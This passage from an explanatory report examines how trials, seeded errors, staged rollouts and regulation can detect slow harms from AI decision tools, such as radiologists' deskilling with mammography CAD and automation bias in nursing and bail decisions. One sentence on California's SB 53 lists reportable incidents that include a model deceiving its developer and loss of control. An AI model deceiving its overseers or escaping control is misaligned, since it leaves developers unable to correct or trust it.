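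Short user trials catch mistakes that people make because a product is confusing. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The participants use the finished product in realistic conditions while observers watch them do every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. A trial with 15 people has a 79% chance of catching a mistake that one user in ten would make, but only a 14% chance if one user in 100 would make it. The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026 but kept the basic approach, according to the human-factors firm Research Collective.

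### Assumptions behind a pass

Software that scores well in testing helps patients only if people respond well to its output. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by researchers who study people working with AI, describes an experiment in which people often responded poorly. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When its predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A drop of more than 100% means they worried more about patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

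Separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm would have suggested that they would work well together, because the nurses easily handled cases that the algorithm found difficult. But the nurses began to get those cases wrong once they saw the algorithm's predictions. People can also check a tool's output less when the tool scores higher. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with an obviously flawed AI spent more time on each application and verified its claims, while recruiters with a better AI worked faster and delegated more to it.

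American rules for programs that mark medical images partly deal with this. They require evidence that the program improves the performance of the people reading the images, according to *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, a page where the medical-software consultancy Innolitics reproduces the rules. However, the studies that provide this evidence can be small and short. Innolitics reports that one study of MammoScreen, a modern program for mammograms, had 14 radiologists and 240 cases.

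A short study predicts later performance only if people keep using the tool as they did at first. In the invented clinic, a one-month trial would have recorded the radiologists finding 96 of every 100 cancers, and ended before that number fell to 92. The FDA's guidance recommends a gap between training and testing because people forget their training, but an hour is sometimes enough, and the longer gaps it mentions are one or more days. That is too little time for people to form a habit of ignoring unmarked scans.

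Average accuracy can also mislead when errors fall much more heavily on some groups than on others. The American rules require enough cases from each important group to estimate how well the program performs for that group. This helps only with groups that someone has thought to examine.

Accuracy tests and fault analysis usually look for wrong outputs, so they miss harm from correct ones. ShotSpotter could detect gunshots perfectly and still delay Chicago's police in reaching emergency callers. An FMEA of the clinic's program would list "fails to mark a cancer", and the maker could show that this happens no more often than promised. It probably wouldn't list "marks cancers so reliably that radiologists stop searching", because the clinic bought the program to mark cancers reliably.

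A fixed pass mark, such as finding 90 of every 100 cancers, protects patients only if whoever set it knew how well people would do without the program. The clinic's radiologists would pass by finding 92 with the program, even if they had found 95 before they had it.

Test results also go out of date. The maker may update the software, or the clinic may buy new scanners. The program itself can change how the clinic works. If it saves each radiologist two hours a day, a manager may give them more scans to read or decide not to replace the next one who retires. The radiologists will then have less time for the careful searching that made the program look safe in the trial.

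### How many cases would a test need?

Even a well-designed comparison can miss a harm that is small in each case. Suppose doctors miss 5.0% of diagnoses without a tool and 5.5% with it. To detect the difference, a tester could compare one group of cases handled with the tool and another handled without it. The number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

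Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). For miss rates of 5.0% and 5.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0995 / 0.000025, or about 31,000 cases per group. Over ten million cases, the same difference means 50,000 more missed diagnoses.

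| Miss rate with the tool (5.0% without it) | Cases needed per group | Extra misses in ten million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 2,200 | 200,000 |
| 6.0% | 8,200 | 100,000 |
| 5.5% | 31,000 | 50,000 |
| 5.1% | 750,000 | 10,000 |

A trial with 1,000 cases per group would have about an 8% chance of detecting the rise to 5.5%. If the trial missed it, the tool's maker could truthfully report that the tool made no statistically significant difference.

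Rare diseases require even larger trials. If the 5% refers to cancers that radiologists miss, each group needs 31,000 women with cancer. At five cancers per 1,000 women screened, each group would have to include more than six million women. The Swedish MASAI trial, with nearly 106,000 women, could rule out a rise of more than 18% in interval cancers, but not a rise of 10%, the relative increase from 5.0% to 5.5%. Cases handled by the same doctor also tend to resemble each other, so 31,000 cases provide less information if they come from 20 doctors than if they come from 2,000.

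Testers can reduce these numbers by using a set of scans with an unusually high share of cancers, and by having the same radiologists read them with and without the program. But radiologists who know that they are in a test and that many of the scans contain cancer may search more carefully than they do at work.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

One tool used in American breast screening did well in early studies but disappointed in practice. In June 1998, the FDA approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram first, then switch on the marks and look again. According to the FDA (1998), the program raised the number of cancers radiologists found in studies from about 80 in 100 to almost 88. About half of the cancers they had been missing had visible signs they had overlooked,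 so a reminder to look again seemed likely to help.

Some early studies measured what the software marked but not how radiologists responded. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* reports that a similar program marked lesions needing action in 23% of earlier mammograms that doctors had read as normal. But a mark helps only if the radiologist takes it seriously, and most marks were false.

Other studies did include radiologists. In one by Freer and Ulissey, described in the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, a gain of only eight, from 41 to 49. The radiologists recorded their own reading of each mammogram, then immediately read it again with CAD's marks. This design can count the extra cancers radiologists find with the marks, but it can't easily detect the ones they would miss if using CAD made their first search less careful, because the readings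 with and without the marks both start with that search.

Radiologists adopted CAD quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002. They had used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008, they used it for 74% of those in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

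The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice came nine years after the approval. Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. With CAD, centres recalled 32% more women for further tests and did 20% more biopsies, with no clear improvement in early detection, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women, down from 90.2% before CAD, NEJM Clinician reports. For every real cancer the software marked, radiologists had to dismiss about 2,000 false marks.

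The extra recalls should not have been a surprise, because they had already appeared in testing. In a test of Second Look with 300 screening exams, ten radiologists recalled 18.1% of women with the program and 15.1% without it. But testing had not established whether radiologists would find enough extra cancers in practice to justify the extra recalls.

Later studies were larger. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that Fenton and colleagues analysed 1.6 million mammograms from seven states and again found more false alarms with CAD and about the same sensitivity for invasive cancer. Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They cleared 91.6% of healthy women with CAD and 91.4% without it,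 and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 exams in both groups.

Even this study was too small to show whether the two-point gap in cancers found was real. By the formula above, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size required about 4,600 cancers in each group, but the group without CAD had only 639.

Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the gap was larger, at 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and clinics may have used CAD more for difficult mammograms. In an earlier experiment by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. This error of omission may explain the gap.

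Other interpretations are more favourable to CAD. Pillar reported for HealthManagement.org that Fenton suggested better digital images might have hidden a benefit CAD once had. In a British randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with CAD found 87.2% of cancers and two readers without it found 87.7%. So CAD may have been a reasonable replacement for a second reader, even if it added little when a single American reader used it.

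This history is better evidence that CAD failed to help than that it caused a harm that grew with use. Lehman and colleagues found the same results when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. CAD is also an old technology. Newer AI programs differ from it, and in the MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it.

The product changed too. Less than seven months after approving ImageChecker, the FDA approved new software for it that made far fewer stray marks, according to beudamed's *P970058 S002*, a medical device database entry. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record lists 26 supplements to the original approval. A five-year trial of the 1998 version would have produced results for a product that clinics no longer used.

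### Looking for harm without malfunction

Engineers have methods for finding harm that can occur even when nothing breaks. One for cars is the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO explains that it covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which can lie in what the designers specified or in how well the system performs. Suppose every part of an automatic brake works as built, but the brake recognises only pedestrians who are standing, not one who has fallen over. The specification is insufficient if the requirements left out fallen pedestrians, and the performance is insufficient if the requirements included them but the camera can't recognise them reliably.

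The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could include a driver looking at a phone because the car keeps itself in its lane. Designers therefore have to consider some effects on people's attention. But the standard applies only to road vehicles, and other standards cover faults and cyberattacks. It focuses on hazards from the vehicle's own functions, so it probably doesn't cover the harm if ten years of assisted driving leave someone unable to drive an older car safely. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

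System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is broader. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes chapters on organisations and on warning signs of growing risk. STPA covers accidents in which components interact unsafely even though none has failed. Thomas notes that these accidents can happen when a system operates exactly as designed.

The analysis has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out. For the clinic, they might go like this:

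1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is a cancer that the radiologists would have found if they had searched properly, and the hazard is that they clear scans without a proper search.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each person gets. The manager sets the number of scans per day, and the radiologist decides whom to recall. She sees the program's marks at once, but may never hear about a cancer she missed.
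3. They identify unsafe actions, such as clearing an unmarked scan after too short a look.
4. They work out how each could come about. The radiologist may believe that unmarked scans are clean because nearly all of them are, and because nobody tells her about the exceptions.

This analysis identifies the clinic's problem without assuming a malfunction. It also points to remedies, such as a limit on daily scans and regular reports of missed cancers. But it can't show whether the radiologists will search less, or whether they will miss four more cancers in 100 or none, so someone still has to measure both.

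The analysts must also choose the right losses to analyze. *E-LENS* (2025) notes that these can include a loss of fairness. If the clinic's analysts name only missed cancers overall as a loss, they may never ask whether the misses are concentrated among women with dense breasts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

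STPA takes expertise too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used it to study algorithms in public services. In one scenario, a citizen lost access to benefits through a combination of opaque software, too much trust in it, a model error and a failure to act. Because the full method was so complex, the researchers asked participants only to map the system, and then used the maps for their own analysis.

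Leveson argues in *A systems approach* that most major accidents follow an organisation's drift into a state of higher risk. She also argues that warning signs should be specific to each system, because decades of searching for general ones have achieved little. For the clinic, a useful sign might be the time radiologists spend on unmarked scans.

### Would better tests before release be enough?

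Many of these gaps come from poor test design, so better tests might close them. Developers can test people and software together, report results for each group, and include people who work without the tool. One recommendation from the nursing experiment is to test people with strong, mediocre and poor AI advice and keep the results separate, because an average can hide rare but severe errors. A test like this could have exposed several of the problems described above. Some testing has already moved in this direction. At a workshop described in CASMI's *AI Safety*, Reva Schwartz of NIST, the US standards agency, presented a programme that assesses what happens when people use AI regularly in realistic settings.

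If an effect takes two years to appear, even a perfect test must run for two years to detect it. In the meantime, people go without a tool that may help them. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, so a two-year delay would have meant thousands more errors. The model's maker would also probably have replaced it before the trial ended.

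Some harms also depend on how widely a tool spreads. A test of one hiring program can't show how often its rejections will coincide with those of other employers, because that depends on what the other employers buy. It also can't show how managers will change staffing once they count on the time the program saves. The researchers who ran the nursing experiment say that no test before release can cover the full variety of real situations, and that their own method is slow and expensive compared with testing software alone.

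A longer list of tests before approval would therefore leave some harms undetected, but regulators and insurers can also limit a tool to some clinics while its effects are studied. Fenton argued in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* that society should not invest broadly in a new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice. Medicare could have paid for CAD at first only in clinics that took part in such a study. If ImageChecker raised detection from 80 cancers in 100 to 88, a study would have needed about 330 cancers in each group, and so about 65,000 women per group, to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement. The United States was performing 38.8 million mammograms a year by the time Lehman and colleagues published their results.

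## Which experiments can reveal slow harms?

A study that gives a tool to only some clinics can still miss a slow harm if it ends too soon or never tests how users perform without the tool. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) writes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. De Jong says longer studies focus on how people trust and rely on AI, not on whether they can still reason without it.

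### Starting clinics in a random order

Gan and Gan, who modelled why organisations let skill fall, propose giving a tool to teams in random order until all of them have it, a staged rollout known as a stepped-wedge design.

Suppose a chain of 12 clinics buys the invented clinic's program. Three clinics, chosen at random, start using it at once, and three more start every six months, so the last three wait 18 months. Every six months, all the radiologists read a different set of old scans without the program, and the researchers already know which scans contain cancer. At the start, radiologists everywhere find 80 of every 100 cancers. Just before the last three clinics start, their radiologists find 79, while those who have used the program for 18 months find 74. Because the rate fell by one point even among radiologists who hadn't used the program, the program probably caused the other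 five points of the six-point fall.

Differences between patients can't explain the gap between clinics that have the AI tool and clinics still waiting for it, because everyone reads the same scans. Events that affected all the clinics at once can't explain it either. If some centres had still been waiting for the AI tool when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, their results would have shown how much the suspension alone changed the detection rate.

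Effort is harder to separate from skill. A staged rollout rules out changes in effort that have nothing to do with the program, such as tiredness after a busy winter. But if using the program makes people try less when it is off, performance will decline only at the clinics that have it, just as it would if their radiologists had lost skill. Researchers could pay a random half of the radiologists in every clinic for accurate readings, and record how long everyone searches. If the five-point gap disappears among the paid radiologists, the others were probably trying less hard. If it remains, lost skill is more likely. Gan and Gan also suggest randomly giving some teams extra training. If training that replaces the lost practice prevents the decline, lack of practice is the likely cause.

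The main weakness of a staged rollout is that the comparison ends when the last clinic starts. The 12 clinics can show the effect of 18 months' use, but not of three years'. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* (Prost, Binik and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with researchers from six staged rollouts in public health. One team, which had tried to improve primary care in Zambia, concluded that the design might suit interventions that work quickly better than those that work slowly.

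Staged rollouts are also vulnerable to changes that happen while they run. More clinics have the program later, so a simple comparison of all readings with and without it would mix its effect with any trend over time. A new clinical guideline would affect both groups of an ordinary trial in the same way, but its effect on a staged rollout depends on how many clinics have already started. Staged rollouts are also demanding to run. One researcher told Prost and colleagues that the design needs "extreme coordination", and another had trouble setting start dates with busy doctors.

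Hospitals have managed it with AI, though. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a staged rollout of software that detects blocked arteries in the brain, at four stroke centres around Houston from January 2021 to February 2022. The researchers didn't randomise individual patients because many staff make urgent decisions about each stroke, and uncertainty about whether an alert would come could have harmed patients. To also study whether staff lost skill, the researchers would have needed to test them without the software.

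### Random cases without the tool

When decisions are less urgent, researchers can hide the tool's output in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind covering 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of them, the judge saw scores for the defendant's risk of missing court or committing a crime, and a recommendation to require cash bail or release the defendant without payment.

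The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9% when the judge couldn't. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way and made no fewer mistakes with the recommendation.

Those mistakes are hard to count because, if the judge requires bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that random assignment solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 750 people without bail, and 150 of them reoffend. With the recommendation, the judge again releases 750, but only 140 reoffend.

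| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail and reoffended | 150 | 140 |
| Released without bail and did not reoffend | 600 | 610 |
| Bail required, but would not have reoffended | N − 600 | N − 610 |

Here N is the number in each group who would not reoffend if released without bail. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned to groups at random. The judge therefore wrongly releases ten fewer people and wrongly requires bail from ten fewer, or 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 defendants. The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell them about it.

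Risk scores can change decisions for particular groups even when the average stays the same. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the scores made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men who had high risk scores.

When harm develops slowly, the gap between performance with and without a program can be misleading. Suppose the invented clinic switches its program off on random days. In the first month, its radiologists find 96 of every 100 cancers with the program and 80 without it, a gap of 16. Two years later they find 92 and 70, a gap of 22. The program appears to have become more useful, although the radiologists have got worse both with and without it. Researchers should track both figures over time, and preferably compare them with results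 from clinics that don't have the program.

Random days without the program also provide practice, which might prevent the loss of skill that researchers are looking for. Rare problems also take a long time to study this way. If the clinic screens 10,000 women a year and finds five cancers per 1,000, switching the program off one day in ten gives researchers about five cancers a year to study. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of cancers caught takes about 290 cancers in each period, or 58 years' worth. The method works much better for bail because courts make bail decisions every day.

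### Taking the tool away again

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues compared doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so anything else that changed over time could affect the comparison. For example, the share of experienced doctors' patients who had symptoms rose from 61% before the tool to 68% afterwards.

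The results for less experienced doctors show another risk, which is that a group's detection rate can change because its members do different shares of the examinations. These seven doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of patients before they had the tool, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. But three of them, who had found fewer polyps than average from the start, performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. This change in who did the examinations would have raised the group's rate to 35.8% even if each doctor's own rate had stayed the same as before the tool, so there is almost no sign that they learned from it. The doctors were also about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so they might have improved even without AI.

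A better version would take the tool away from a random half of the doctors, while similar doctors who had never had it continued as before. Researchers could then test everyone immediately and again after one and three months. A quick recovery would suggest the doctors had been making less effort or needed only a little practice, while a slow one would suggest a more serious loss of skill.

### People who never get the tool

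Some effects take longer to appear than any staged rollout can last. To study them, an institution can keep a permanent comparison group. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose this for medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. They suggest treating some patients without guidance from the score and using those patients' outcomes to update it, so that the score's effect on treatment can't distort the new training data.

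The comparison group should be large enough to train a good score but no larger. Suppose a hospital network has 100,000 patients, going without the score leads to one extra bad outcome for every 50 people, and errors in a score trained on n people cause 1.8/n extra bad outcomes for each patient who gets it. With 1,000 people in the comparison group, there are 20 extra bad outcomes in that group and 178 among everyone else. With 3,000 people, the figures are 60 and 58, and with 10,000 they are 200 and 16. The total is lowest with a group of about 3,000. If the network had four times as many patients, the best group size would only double.

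Comparing patients treated with and without the tool doesn't show how it affects staff. If the same doctors treat both groups, their habits and skills may change for both. Studying lost skill requires doctors who don't use the tool at all, and studying upskilling inhibition requires trainees who learn without it. Such groups are expensive and hard to maintain. Doctors change jobs, and after five years the clinics without the tool may differ from the others in many ways. An institution could choose new patients for the comparison group every year so that the same people don't always go without the tool, but staff must stay in their group long enough for a difference in skill to appear.

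### Measuring what people can do alone

Regular tests of unaided performance are easier to run, because they can use old cases and take only a few hours. Schools already give them as closed-book exams. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The researchers did not randomly assign students to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed from the rest in other ways.

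Gan and Gan show how to use the sensitivity index, d′, to interpret tests in which an organisation has the same people review cases with and without an automated checker. The cases are new to them, and the correct answers are known. In Gan and Gan's model, people detect 91.1% of errors with the medium checker and 50.0% without it, while wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases in both conditions.

| | d′ | d′² |
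|---|---|---|
| With the checker | 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Without the checker | 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 | 2.71 |
| What the checker adds | | 6.25 |

The last row shows the difference in d′² because the squares add up in the model. The organisation should then test the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker's own d′ is 2.5, its d′² is 6.25. This equals the amount it adds to people's d′², so they are making full use of it.

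Suppose the checker's own d′ is 3.0, so its d′² is 9. Adding people's 2.71 gives 11.71, which should raise the detection rate to about 96%. People using the checker reach only 91.1%. They may be deferring to it when it's wrong, or relying on the same evidence the checker uses. To tell which, the organisation can look at errors that the checker misses. If people catch them when working alone but not when using the checker, they are deferring to it. If they miss them either way, they are relying on the same evidence. A checker that outputs only "pass" or "fail" can also cause a shortfall, because people can't see how close each case was.

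Scoring the checker again each year on recent work would also reveal whether it had quietly become worse.

These tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, and that of d′² is about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish the d′² of 2.71 that people have in this example from the 8.56 they would need to detect 90% of errors alone. A test of this size is far too small to detect the 0.37 loss in d′² that the model predicts after one period without practice. Reliably detecting that loss would take about 75 people, each tested before and after, even if they all lost skill at the same rate. Because the false-alarm rate is low, increasing the number of sound cases from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error of d′ to 0.16.

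Repeated tests can show that people have changed but not why. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* makes this point about the month-long chatbot study by Rani and colleagues, which had no comparison group without AI. These tests are therefore best used to measure performance in a staged rollout.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known error that testers plant among ordinary cases, so people don't know when they are being tested. Airport security has the most experience with the method. Software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the image was planted.

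*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing.

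A screener's score depends heavily on luck unless it covers many images. For at least 70% of the variation between screeners' scores to reflect real differences, each screener had to see 93 planted images in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The number rose because screeners eventually found over 90% of the images, which made it hard to tell good screeners from very good ones.

The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the planted images. The airport kept about 1,000 images in each of its two libraries and replaced at least 10% a year, so screeners could see the same gun many times. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at an international airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Screeners also found a larger share of planted images than of smuggled items, so a screener who finds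 90% of planted threats probably finds a smaller share of real ones. Testers can reduce these problems by replacing images often, starting with the easiest, and by occasionally running covert tests.

Planting threats also affects how well screeners search, because people are more likely to miss something they almost never see, and planted images make threats less rare. This is good for safety, but the results don't show how well screeners would search without the planted images. The airport's data also had no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′.

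Radiologists at the invented clinic once found six in ten of the cancers that the program left unmarked, and now they find two in ten. With seeded errors, the clinic could detect a fall that large using only about 20 planted scans in each period. Without them, it would have to wait four years for 20 unmarked cancers to turn up. The clinic could plant old scans of cancers that the program really missed, and remove each one from the system as soon as a radiologist had read it. But the scans would reveal only the kinds of mistakes that somebody had thought to plant.

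### Varying the quality of the advice

In Joint Activity Testing, researchers study people and AI together across increasingly difficult cases, some where the AI does well and others where it misleads them. The method's developers used it in the nursing experiment that AI Frontiers describes. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) calls that experiment one of the largest of its kind.

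Participants worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting important data, or with both. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10.

Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. The most accurate predictions improved performance by about 60%, which would widen the gap to 4.8 points. The most misleading ones lowered performance by about 110%, which would reverse the gap, with other patients rated 0.3 points higher than emergencies.

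The highlighted notes might have helped participants notice a bad prediction, but adding them made no significant difference. Notes without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect on judgement. The researchers' further analysis suggests that participants didn't reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, so telling them to try harder might not help much.

Nearly all the participants were students, and rating a past case is easier than caring for several patients on a night shift. A single session also can't show how people will respond to bad advice after two years of mostly good advice. An employer could find out by repeating the test every year with new cases, though each test needs expert planning.

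### Is it wrong to withhold a helpful tool?

Several of these experiments delay or remove a tool that may help people. Suppose the invented clinic switched its program off one day in ten when the program was new. Its radiologists would see about five cancers a year on those days and find 80% of them instead of 96%. They would miss roughly one extra cancer every 15 months, so a patient would have good reason to object.

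Prost and colleagues argue that a staged rollout needs more justification than the apparent fairness of giving everyone the tool eventually. Making people wait at random is hard to justify without equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about whether they would be better off with the tool. They argue that the uncertainty can be about the size of the benefit, whether it appears in a particular setting, or the balance of benefits and harms. A tool that clearly helps in its first month can therefore still have uncertain enough longer-term effects to justify a three-year study.

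The objection is weakest when a tool can't reach everyone at once. If a company has twelve clinics to supply and can install its program in only three every six months, nine have to wait at first, and choosing the order at random is no worse for patients than choosing it by which manager asked first. The organisers of a community health insurance scheme in Burkina Faso couldn't start everywhere at once, so they picked the first places at random and explained this to villagers.

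The case against withholding a tool is strongest when its benefit is large and well established. AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors so much at Penda Health that keeping it from some clinics for years just to study clinicians' skill would be hard to defend. Penda could instead test its clinicians on past cases or plant known errors, neither of which denies any patient the tool. Where researchers need real cases read without a tool, a second person can check each one with the tool soon afterwards. This takes staff time and delays some results, and the first reader may search less carefully knowing that someone else will check, but it is much better for patients than a missed cancer.

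Making everyone use a tool also carries a risk, because the tool may be harmful. A staged rollout delays any harm for some people and lets the researchers stop before the last clinics start. They should decide in advance what result would make them stop.

### Matching the experiment to the harm

Most institutions can't afford all of these experiments, and a small test that measures the relevant harm is often more useful than a large trial that doesn't. The table lists the cheapest design that could show each harm. Two of these designs require comparing groups or tools directly.

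| Harm | Cheapest design that can show it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice | Joint Activity Testing, with results for good and bad advice kept separate | People may behave differently at work |
| People stop searching where the tool finds nothing | Seeded errors that the tool misses | People may recognise the planted cases |
| Experienced staff lose skill | Repeated unaided tests during a staged rollout | Staff may make less effort when the tool is off |
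| Trainees fail to gain skill | Random assignment of trainees to learn with or without the tool, then an unaided test for all | Trainees may use other AI tools on their own |
| Errors fall on one group | Tests with and without the tool on enough known cases from each group | Nobody may have thought to examine the affected group |
| Many institutions wrongly refuse the same people | The same set of suitable applicants run through several institutions' tools | Staff may overrule the tools |
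| The tool's use distorts its own records | A random comparison group of people whose treatment the tool does not guide | Staff may treat the group differently because they have used the tool on others |

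## What do incident reports and safety laws miss, and what can monitoring add?

An experiment covers a few clinics or courts for a few years, but the tool it studies may stay in use longer and spread to thousands of other places. After the experiment ends, people can learn of harm through incident reports or by continuing to measure results. Safety laws rely mostly on incident reports, which suit sudden accidents better than slow harms.

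### Europe's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many tools for hiring, lending, welfare and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the tool, to report serious incidents to the authorities.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other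 incidents.

In principle, this could include some slow harms. The invented clinic's radiologists now miss eight cancers in every 100, and they would have caught four of those before their habits changed. Any one missed cancer therefore has a 50% chance of being due to the change. The Act requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and 50% might qualify. But that figure comes from comparing years of cases, so nobody can get it from one patient's file. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while separate device rules cover injuries.

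Article 72 comes closer to the monitoring that slow harms require. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, without waiting for an incident. But the purpose of this monitoring is to check that the system still complies with the Act. The clinic's program still marks 90 cancers in 100, so its maker could monitor it for ten years and find nothing wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that Article 72 doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

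Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to choose overseers with suitable training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and keep its logs for at least six months. Awareness of automation bias is a weak defence, since the Pakistani physicians followed planted errors despite their training in AI. Neither article requires anyone to measure how often staff follow wrong advice, or how well they work without the system. If the clinic had kept its logs for only six months, it would have no record from before its two-year decline to compare with its current results.

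In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 kept their original date of 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems. The regulation also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

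The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its publisher keeps up to date. The EU also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Tools already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of an old model. If the maker of the clinic's program sold its first copy in 2027 and never redesigned it, the program would stay exempt however much radiologists' reading changed. The main exception is for tools meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

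### Rules in California, product liability and the FDA

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft or unauthorised modification of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that made doctors slightly worse at diagnosis could injure far more than 50 people without meeting this definition, because the injuries would not come from a single incident.

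The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from a manufacturer for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property or lost data. They normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

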